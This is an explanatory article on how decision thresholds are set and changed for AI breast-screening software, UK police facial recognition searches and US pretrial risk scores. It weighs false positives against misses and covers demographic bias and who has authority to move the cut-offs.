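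*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women in the trial. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, or about two extra recalls for each extra cancer found. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives results for the whole trial, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

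The trial also used a second cut-off, which marked roughly the top 1% of scores as extra high risk. Springer Medicine reports that this group contained 490 women in the interim results. Radiologists cleared most of them but recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. That was more than half of the 244 cancers found in the AI group.

The trial's main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

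The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would be about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. Choosing that margin was also a value judgment about how large a possible rise in missed cancers to tolerate for the sake of AI's other benefits.

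Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result in both groups. Radiologists with AI were therefore better at telling which women had cancer. If they had just become more willing to recall women, more healthy women would have had false alarms.

### PRAIM: 60% normal, 1.5% suspicious

The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI system came from Vara, which employs some of the study's authors.

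Vara's system used two thresholds. It tagged low-scoring mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram with a very high score, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The thresholds were set on older German mammograms so that an average of 60% would get the "normal" tag and 1.5% would be suspicious enough for an alert. Because these targets are shares of all mammograms, they fix how much work the system saves or creates without specifying its error rates.

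With the two thresholds, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds about 1,077. That led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 1.7 false positives for each cancer found. By comparison, English units would get at least 45 false positives for each extra dangerous cancer found if they raised their recall rates on later screens above 2.6%. The alerts may have added fewer than 204 diagnoses, because the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some of the cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues, however, say that radiologists would have missed all 204 without the alerts.

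Radiologists who used the AI also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms it had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal", the programme would have saved more than half of the reading work and avoided 1,885 false positives, but missed those 20 cancers. That is about 94 false positives avoided per missed cancer. The Dutch radiologists in van der Waal and colleagues' study stopped at the point where finding one more cancer would have meant flagging 34 more women, so by their standard it would be better to leave these mammograms unread. But radiologists who see a "normal" tag may look less carefully, in which case a careful reading would have found more than 20 cancers.

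Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted because radiologists could choose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, and some used it for the "normal" ones and switched to other software for the rest. In the raw data, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The adjustment is reasonable and passed several checks, but the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on it.

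### More cancers, or more overdiagnosis?

A higher detection rate helps patients only if the extra cancers would have done harm. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the UK's governments on screening, warned in its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) that finding harmless cancers could lead to needless treatment and shift the balance of benefits and harms.

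PRAIM gives the worry some support. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS, the non-invasive kind that doctors are most likely to overdiagnose. The rise in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could be due to chance. About half of the extra cancers in MASAI's interim results were also non-invasive.

The full MASAI results look better. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Its expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. But some small invasive cancers would also never have caused symptoms, so the type of cancer alone can't show whether detecting it helped the patient.

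Interval cancers are a better test, since finding only harmless cancers would not reduce them. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, and fewer large ones with AI. This is encouraging, though the difference in the overall rate of interval cancers could be due to chance. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. The other 1.2 would have appeared after those two years, or never. Counting cancers at the women's next few screens would help to separate these two possibilities, because if the AI found cancers early, the AI group should have correspondingly fewer later.

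Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's AI system on old mammograms from 115,973 British women whose later history they knew. It flagged 25% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer. Few of those cancers can have been harmless, since they were found without screening. So AI can find cancers that matter, but the study doesn't show how many harmless ones it also finds.

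Moving the threshold may not help much with this problem. If the training data label every biopsy-proven cancer "malignant", the system learns to give harmless DCIS a high score too. Training it to tell harmless DCIS from dangerous cancer would require labels that doctors can't yet provide.

### How a software upgrade trebled the recall rate

Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 screens that a Scottish service carried out between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%.

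Mia ranked the women well. A randomly chosen woman with cancer would score higher than a randomly chosen woman without it about 95% of the time. The fault was in the cut-off, which nobody had tested on images from this model of X-ray machine.

The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of the service's screening data, and the company used it to produce a new threshold of 0.2938. The researchers then looked at the results month by month and saw the recall rate jump on four machines at different times, each jump coinciding with an upgrade to the machine's own software. Before the upgrade, Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in a month, and afterwards between 23.8% and 38.6%. Mia had not changed, and the human readers did no worse on the new images.

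Kheiron then set a threshold of 0.2712 for the old version of the machine software and 0.4319 for the new one. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them. The service had found 303 cancers in those screens.

| | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 21,631 |
| Mia, two new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 5,619 |
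| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 2,185 |

The new thresholds detected 21 fewer of these cancers but avoided about 16,000 false positives, or roughly 760 for each cancer no longer detected. Hardly anyone would defend the original thresholds. Even with the new ones, Mia would exceed the NHS limits on recall if it made the decision alone. Kheiron itself recommends using Mia alongside human readers.

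A woman with a score of 0.35 would now be recalled if her machine had the old software and cleared if it had the new. Separate thresholds treat women more equally than a single one would have, because the upgrade raised the scores of healthy women. If a regulator had approved 0.2938 and banned any change, the recall rate would have tripled. The service wants to keep its error rates steady, and sometimes it can do that only by moving the threshold.

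New versions of the AI can cause the same problem. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that 93.5% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 in a newer version of an AI system, compared with 87.1% in version 1.7, which MASAI had used. A clinic that applied MASAI's rule with newer software would be using a combination that MASAI didn't test. Mammography machines can also differ within a national programme. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, most of those in the UK programme, and found a range of software versions and image settings, though it didn't measure their effect on AI.

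### Resetting the threshold in a working clinic

Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem with Google's system. They chose a threshold for each screening service using images from about 2016, then ran the AI at two London services from late 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. After two weeks, the AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

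The researchers reset the thresholds, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of disputed cases. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, where it was still more than five percentage points above the human readers' rate.

The rule relied on recall rates because no other measure was available so soon. A clinic can see within days that an AI system is flagging too many women, but it takes years to find out that the system is missing cancers. The whole London trial included only 73 women with screen-detected cancer. A clinic that adjusts its threshold whenever recalls look high will therefore tend to correct false positives quickly and misses slowly, if at all.

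In its next study, GEMINI, the Aberdeen team took the opposite approach and paused changes to the X-ray machines. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mia, used as a safety net for 10,889 women, flagged 1,345 whom two human readers had cleared. Senior readers looked again and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. A stricter threshold would have led to 896 reviews, 45 recalls and 10 cancers found. The lower threshold therefore led to 449 more reviews and nine more false positives for one more cancer found, though a single case is weak evidence for any ratio.

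Kheiron had advised recalibrating Mia before the study began, but "time and governance constraints" prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds based on the older data. Rules that guard against careless changes to a threshold can also prevent people from correcting it.

### Who may change the threshold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a product in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again each time.

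A plan for a mammography system could say, for example, that after a machine upgrade the company will reset the threshold using a set number of local images, and will release the new setting only if sensitivity and the recall rate stay within stated limits. The FDA would then approve a procedure and a range of acceptable errors instead of one number, which suits the problem in Aberdeen much better. But the FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective, and many thresholds could pass that test, so somebody still has to choose among them.

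The UK National Screening Committee, which makes recommendations on major changes to screening programmes (*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, 2021), has not recommended AI for routine breast screening. The review behind its position found too little evidence, including on how well preset thresholds work. In 2023 the committee invited researchers to lead a study in working clinics.

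That deals with whether to adopt AI, but a service that adopts it will need new thresholds much more often than a national committee can review them. So far manufacturers have set most of these thresholds. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to Kelly and colleagues' study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to find the best threshold for that centre's recall rate. A threshold set this way keeps whatever balance between false alarms and missed cancers the centre already had. The Aberdeen researchers doubted that many centres had the data or expertise to set thresholds themselves, and suggested a national framework with shared test images.

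The UK's EDITH trial has no results yet. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it is due to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres between May 2026 and November 2028. It will compare standard reading with AI as a second reader and AI as triage. Women who opt out before or at their appointment will have their mammograms read by two people without AI, according to the University of Warwick's information sheet (2026).

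EDITH's researchers have stated their criteria for success in advance. They would consider finding at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women clinically important, and they allow the recall rate to rise by no more than two per 1,000. They set the recall limit after consulting representatives of patients and the public, so people who might be affected by the errors had some say in it. The limit is demanding, because at those two figures AI would cause only one false positive for each extra cancer found. A system that found one more cancer per 1,000 women but recalled ten more women would fail, even though English units without AI would have to recall many more than ten extra women to find one more dangerous cancer.

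## UK police: the match threshold in facial recognition searches

British police often have a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, but no name. They can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos of people taken in custody. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, says forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month (*Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software). Police call the searches retrospective because they use existing images, unlike live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera.

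The search software, made by Cognitec, compares the suspect's face with the custody photos and scores each pair for similarity. It then lists the photos with the highest scores. Police set the maximum length of the list and the face-match threshold, which is the minimum score a photo needs to be listed. The threshold makes it possible for a search to return no photos. Without one, every search would produce a list, even if the suspect had never been arrested and everybody on the list was the wrong person.

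A trained operator then compares the listed photos with the picture of the suspect. If the operator thinks one matches, an investigating officer checks the match again and looks for other evidence. The threshold therefore determines which faces a person looks at, much as a threshold does when AI sorts mammograms for radiologists.

A false positive mostly affects someone other than the person in the picture. It puts a stranger with a custody photo on a list of possible suspects. A miss leaves the right person off the list, which harms the victims of that crime, and perhaps of later ones, unless the police identify the offender another way.

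### The laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

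In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photo of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photo of the volunteer, so any result was wrong. NPL then calculated how each threshold would have changed the results. The correct match rate is the software's sensitivity, and the false match rate is its false positive rate.

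| Threshold | Correct match rate (person in the database) | False match rate (person not in the database) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents 250 false results in every 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database. It also causes 160 more misses in every 10,000 searches for people who are. To compare the two errors, one has to know how many searches are of each kind. If half are for people in the database, then 10,000 searches work out like this:

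| Lowering the threshold | Extra correct matches | Extra false matches | False matches per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 275 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 80 | 125 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 25 | 520 | 21 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 15 | 975 | 65 |

The first reduction in the threshold looks well worth making, and the last looks like a very bad choice. But if only a tenth of searches are for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 produces 14 false matches for each extra correct one, instead of 1.6.

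The volunteers' pictures were also much better than most police pictures. They included selfies and phone photos taken outdoors, but the faces were large and generally sharp. NPL warns that scores can shift with image quality, so police may need different thresholds for different kinds of image.

### Whose searches go wrong

The averages hide large differences between groups.

| Person searched for | False match rate at 0.80 | False match rate at 0.85 | Correct match rate at 0.90 |
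|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At 0.80, the false match rate was also higher for women than for men (3.8% against 1.5%), and for people under 42 than for older people. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but even 5% would be far above the rate for white people.

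Because of these gaps, how far an officer should trust a result depends on who the suspect is. Suppose that a tenth of searches are for people in the database and the threshold is 0.80. In 10,000 searches for white suspects, the software would find the right person about 987 times and return a false result about 4 times. In 10,000 searches for Black women, it would find the right person 994 times and return a false result about 890 times. An officer who gets a result for a white suspect could be nearly certain that the right person is on the list, while for a Black woman the chance would be about 53%.

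Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so most of the extra errors in searches for Black women affect innocent Black women. NPL also estimated who would be falsely matched at the top of the list, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White men made up about 69% of the arrests NPL used but 29% of the false top matches. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of false top matches, and Black women made up 1% and 9%. NPL notes that whom the police search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

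Differences in base rates between groups, which can also cause unequal error rates, can't explain these results because NPL measured the false match rate only in searches for people who were not in the database.

A higher threshold makes false matches rarer for every group, but it can widen the gap between groups in missed matches. At 0.90, the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A separate threshold for each group could even out one kind of error across groups, much as separate thresholds for old and new X-ray software did in Aberdeen. However, police would have to sort suspects by ethnicity and sex before each search, often from a poor picture.

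### Raised in 2024, then lowered again

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces across the country. In September 2024, chiefs learned that NPL had found that false matches were more common in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

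Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing possible matches from 56% to 14%. The NPCC acknowledged that the change significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but said it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit".

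After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests showed that the system returned seven times as many correct matches as before. However, false positives were more common for women than for men, and performance varied between racial groups.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. But the police have a stronger reason than convenience, because a lost lead can mean that a rapist stays free. This defence works only if enough of the lost leads were correct, and counting possible matches can't show that, because a threshold of zero would produce a possible match in every search.

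Police forces that wanted more leads from facial recognition searches could complain to a council of their own chiefs, which had the power to lower the match threshold. In a criminal trial, by contrast, police who think too many defendants are going free can't ask for a lower standard of proof.

### Why so many possible matches disappeared

The fall from 56% to 14% is far larger than expected from the laboratory results. At a threshold of 0.80, NPL's rates imply possible matches in 56% of searches if about 55% of searches are for people in the database. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would then reduce the figure only to 54%. Even raising it from 0.70 to 0.90, the widest step in NPL's table, wouldn't produce so large a fall. If 14% of searches gave possible matches at 0.90, about 43% would have done so at 0.70.

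One likely reason is the size of the database. The police search about 19 million photos, more than 100 times as many as NPL used, so a stranger who looks like the suspect is much more likely to turn up. As a rough illustration, suppose that every additional 180,000 photos brought the same independent chance of a false match. For people not in the database, the false match rate would then be about 94% at a threshold of 0.80 and 19% at 0.85. These figures are probably too high, because false matches cluster around certain faces and the real database has a different mix of people, but they illustrate how raising the threshold slightly could remove a huge number of results, nearly all of them wrong.

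Image quality could have the same effect for the opposite reason. A blurred face seen from above may score poorly even against a photo of the same person. If many correct matches were scoring just above the old threshold, the new one would have removed them, and forces were right to complain.

Both things probably happened, but the documents give only the number of searches that stopped producing possible matches, not how many of the lost matches were correct.

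The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* reports that Police Scotland made 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, of which 57, or 1.5%, produced positive matches or leads. If the rate was similar elsewhere, only about one in 37 of the searches that returned a possible match at the old threshold led anywhere. Most of the possible matches that forces lost in 2024 would then have been false or of no use to them.

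Scotland may not be typical, however, and the review could count only successes for which it had evidence. The few good leads may also have been among the first results that the higher threshold removed. If it had removed half of them, police would have lost a lead in less than 1% of searches, but at 25,000 searches a month, that would be nearly 190 leads a month.

The police could find out by taking old searches in which other evidence later established who the suspect was, running them again at both thresholds, and counting how often the search returns the right person at each. The NHS does something similar when it reviews the earlier mammograms of women who later developed breast cancer. The check would favour cases that police solved, but it would still be far better evidence than the number of possible matches.

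### Does human review make up for a low threshold?

The police case for a low threshold is that a false match does very little harm if somebody catches it. The Home Office says results are intelligence, meaning leads to follow up, and can't be used as evidence. Officers must look at every possible match and find other evidence before they act on it. On this view, a false match usually takes an operator only a moment to dismiss, while a miss may leave a serious crime unsolved, so the expected-cost rule would favour a low threshold.

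The argument is sound if the checks work, but faces are hard to check because the software picks out those most similar to the suspect's. The wrong people on the list are therefore the ones an operator is most likely to mistake for the suspect. Looking at the same two photos again adds little independent information, while an alibi or phone record adds more because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

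His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined the checks at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

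Inspectors also found problems at the start of the process. Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, which exposes people who shouldn't be in the database to false matches.

The inspectorate's findings contradict the Home Office's 2025 statement that officers "always" look for corroborating evidence. They don't show that the checks usually fail, since "some investigators" could mean a few people or a large minority. But with a low threshold, police rely on the checks almost every time. In the year to March 2026, police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Somebody therefore had to decide whether a face was the right one in about 216,000 searches. If they wrongly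 accepted a match in 1% of these, more than 2,000 people a year would come under suspicion by mistake.

Nobody knows how often that happens. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that doesn't cover people whom police questioned and then let go. CaraComp also reports that police don't always log their use of the system, so a person may have no way of finding out why they became a suspect. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold police forces to account, complained of a "concerning in-built bias". It said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", as DIGIT reported.

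In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. These searches could solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. But investigations about to close often have little other evidence, so officers will find it harder to confirm or rule out a match.

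### The number that police won't publish

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police were using. But the Home Office's summary says that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches for people in the database. In NPL's table, that rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. So unless the Home Office rounded up, the threshold at the end of 2025 was about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of test searches for people not in the database gave a false result.

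The same summary says the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". At a threshold of 0.80, those circumstances include searches for women, Black and Asian people, and anyone under 42. Readers would need both the threshold and NPL's table to know how much the phrase covers.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said meaningful oversight required research to be published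 promptly.

Police are more open about live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and officers may stop anyone whose score is high enough. The Metropolitan Police's threshold of 0.60 is public. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that at this setting the force's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false. The alerts led to 962 arrests.

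The thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 aren't comparable, because the live system uses different software, made by NEC, with its own scoring scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Equitability study* (2023) tested that software too. Police also have good reason to avoid false positives in live use, because each one can lead officers to stop an innocent person in the street within seconds. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom a live system wrongly identified in London, says that officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

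False alerts are also easier to count in live operations, since officers can check the person's identity on the spot. But the figures leave out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. Publishing a threshold doesn't guarantee a system works well, either. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

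Disclosing the match threshold would let defence lawyers and regulators look up how often the software returned a stranger at that setting in NPL's test. It is hard to see how disclosure would help suspects avoid detection, a risk that might justify secrecy, because someone who wants to defeat a search will cover their face whether the threshold is 0.75 or 0.85.

### New software and a new law

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is to replace the software. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) covers NPL's test of an algorithm from the company Idemia, which the government intends to use in a new national face-matching service. Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 that the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces would get it "from next year",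 meaning 2027.

That announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". In 2025 the Home Office was more careful, saying police could use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". But the old software also has such a setting for false matches, since NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at 0.85. If forces again find that a stricter threshold gives them too few leads, they may want to lower it on the new system too, and the test results for the stricter setting would no longer apply.

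Better software should still help, though it may not remove the differences between groups. In research covered by the Federation of American Scientists and cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system of March 2025 gave 358 false positives for West African women over 65 for every one it gave for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

The inspectorate found that no comprehensive law governs facial recognition, which makes it harder for forces to know what they may do and what safeguards they need. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promises a law that gives police specific powers and duties. It also plans to create a single independent body to take over and expand the work of existing regulators.

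The new body will advise on standards and monitor whether forces follow them. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government will also write a statutory code of practice and require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race.

Until then, the ICO can audit forces under data protection law. In August 2026, it reported that compliance was "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It asked forces to improve senior oversight and training, keep clear records, and make sure images for retrospective searches came from appropriate sources.

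The new testing requirement would have exposed the bias in the old software, but it might not have prevented the events of 2024. The police already had test results and had acted on them, but then lowered the threshold again without telling the regulator. To prevent that, a law would have to specify who may change the threshold, what evidence they need, and whom they must tell. The government didn't mention thresholds when it announced its plans.

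Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how national technical and operational standards will emerge, who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. The Police Reform Bill is due to set out the details, but the government had not yet put it before Parliament when he wrote in mid-November 2026.

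## US courts: when a risk score justifies detention before trial

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Many judges now see a score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or face a new arrest. A false positive means jailing someone who would have come to court and committed no crime. A false negative means releasing someone who then commits a crime.

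Judges find out about their false negatives more easily than their false positives, unlike clinics that use AI on mammograms. On the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7), the economist Megan Stevenson explains that a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face hostile press coverage or even lose their job. When a judge jails a harmless person, nobody finds out that the person was harmless, because they never get the chance to behave well outside. Judges therefore have a personal reason to prefer false positives.

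### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent tool of this kind. The foundation Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

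NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, lists the fixed number of points for each fact in its *PSA Scoring Grids*. On the new-arrest scale, being under 23 adds two points and a felony conviction adds one. A 22-year-old with another case pending (three points), one misdemeanour conviction (one point) and a court date missed last year (one point) therefore scores seven.

Software then converts the points to the 1-to-6 scales and the flag, so the first cut-offs determine how many points make a 6. The tool's builders set these cut-offs, which are the same everywhere. The law professor Jessica Eaglin argued in 2017 that such cut-offs are policy choices, even though tool builders make them rather than legislators. The data can show how often people with seven points are arrested again, but not whether that is often enough to justify the top label.

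Each jurisdiction then uses its own matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial's *Release Conditions Matrix*, a training page for PSA users, describes the matrix as a local policy that officials and community partners develop. Two jurisdictions can treat the same scores very differently. For a defendant who scores 6 on both scales, New Jersey recommends jail, while the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department in California assigns release level 3.

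### How New Jersey sets its cut-offs

New Jersey has largely replaced cash bail with this system since 2017 and publishes the whole procedure. Under the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), defendants get "No Release Recommended" if they score 6 on either scale, have both a violence flag and a violent current charge, or had two earlier arrests still pending at the time of the alleged offence. Defendants who score 5 on both scales are normally recommended for release with home detention or an electronic tag. Some charges, including murder, lead to a no-release recommendation whatever the scores. If the law doesn't allow detention for the current charge, the recommendation drops to monitoring.

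The state's courts control the matrix, and many people have tried to move its cut-offs. At first, the recommendation for the highest-risk defendants was either detention or release on stringent conditions. In March 2017 the courts' acting administrative director changed the wording to "No Release Recommended". The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) explained that detention had always been the preferred option. In the case before it, a trial judge who did not have that clarification had released the defendant. A month later, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) passed on complaints from police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify both the PSA and the matrix. Unlike British police chiefs, who could lower their own facial recognition threshold, New Jersey's police had to ask the courts to change the matrix.

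The legislature can overrule the courts. In 2022 it required a recommendation against release for certain gun charges, and the state's Supreme Court updated the matrix to match (New Jersey Judiciary, 2022). This effectively sets the threshold at zero for those charges. When legislators asked in 2026 how well each of their amendments had worked, the New Jersey Judiciary replied that there were "no known metrics that would measure the efficacy of each statutory amendment".

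### What happens to people with a "high risk" label

The New Jersey Judiciary also gave legislators the actual outcomes for defendants whom judges released in 2021, 2022 and 2023:

| PSA result | Charged again before trial |
|---|---|
| New-arrest score of 1 | under 12%, any new offence |
| New-arrest score of 6 | over 61%, any new offence |
| No violence flag | about 8%, violent offence |
| Violence flag | over 17%, violent offence |

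The tool ranks people well, and the judiciary concludes that it is working. But about 83% of the released defendants with a violence flag faced no new violent charge, so if judges had jailed them all, they would have detained about five people who weren't going to face such a charge for each one who was.

These rates leave out the people whom judges detained, who may have been more dangerous. They are based on charges, so they include some innocent people and miss crimes that never led to a charge. They also cover the whole period before trial, so they don't show how much crime one month in jail would prevent.

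A judge who sees only "6" or "high risk" has to guess at these percentages. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tell users to report each score separately and to show the result for every factor, so a defence lawyer can catch mistakes in the record. The Calaveras matrix also prints the probabilities beside the scores. It lists a defendant with a new-arrest score of 6 as "47% Likely Arrest Free" and one with a score of 6 for missing court as 65% likely to appear. If New Jersey's figure for court appearances is similar, its matrix recommends jail for people who would probably appear, even if their risk of a new arrest is moderate.

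### The probability that the law leaves out

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets federal judges detain people charged with certain serious crimes if no conditions of release would "reasonably assure" the safety of others. The government must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. The Supreme Court upheld the Act six to three in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a court may detain someone who presents "an identified and articulable threat". He also wrote that liberty is the norm and detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception".

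Neither the Act nor the ruling specifies what probability of harm justifies detention. The standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, doesn't settle this either, because it only sets how sure a judge must be about the risk. A judge can be 95% sure that a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a violent crime, and the standard doesn't determine whether a 10% chance is high enough to justify detention.

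One could instead read the standard as requiring clear and convincing evidence that the defendant *will* commit a crime. If that means a probability of about 75%, then no PSA score would be enough by itself in New Jersey, where even defendants with the top score of 6 have a 61% chance of any new charge.

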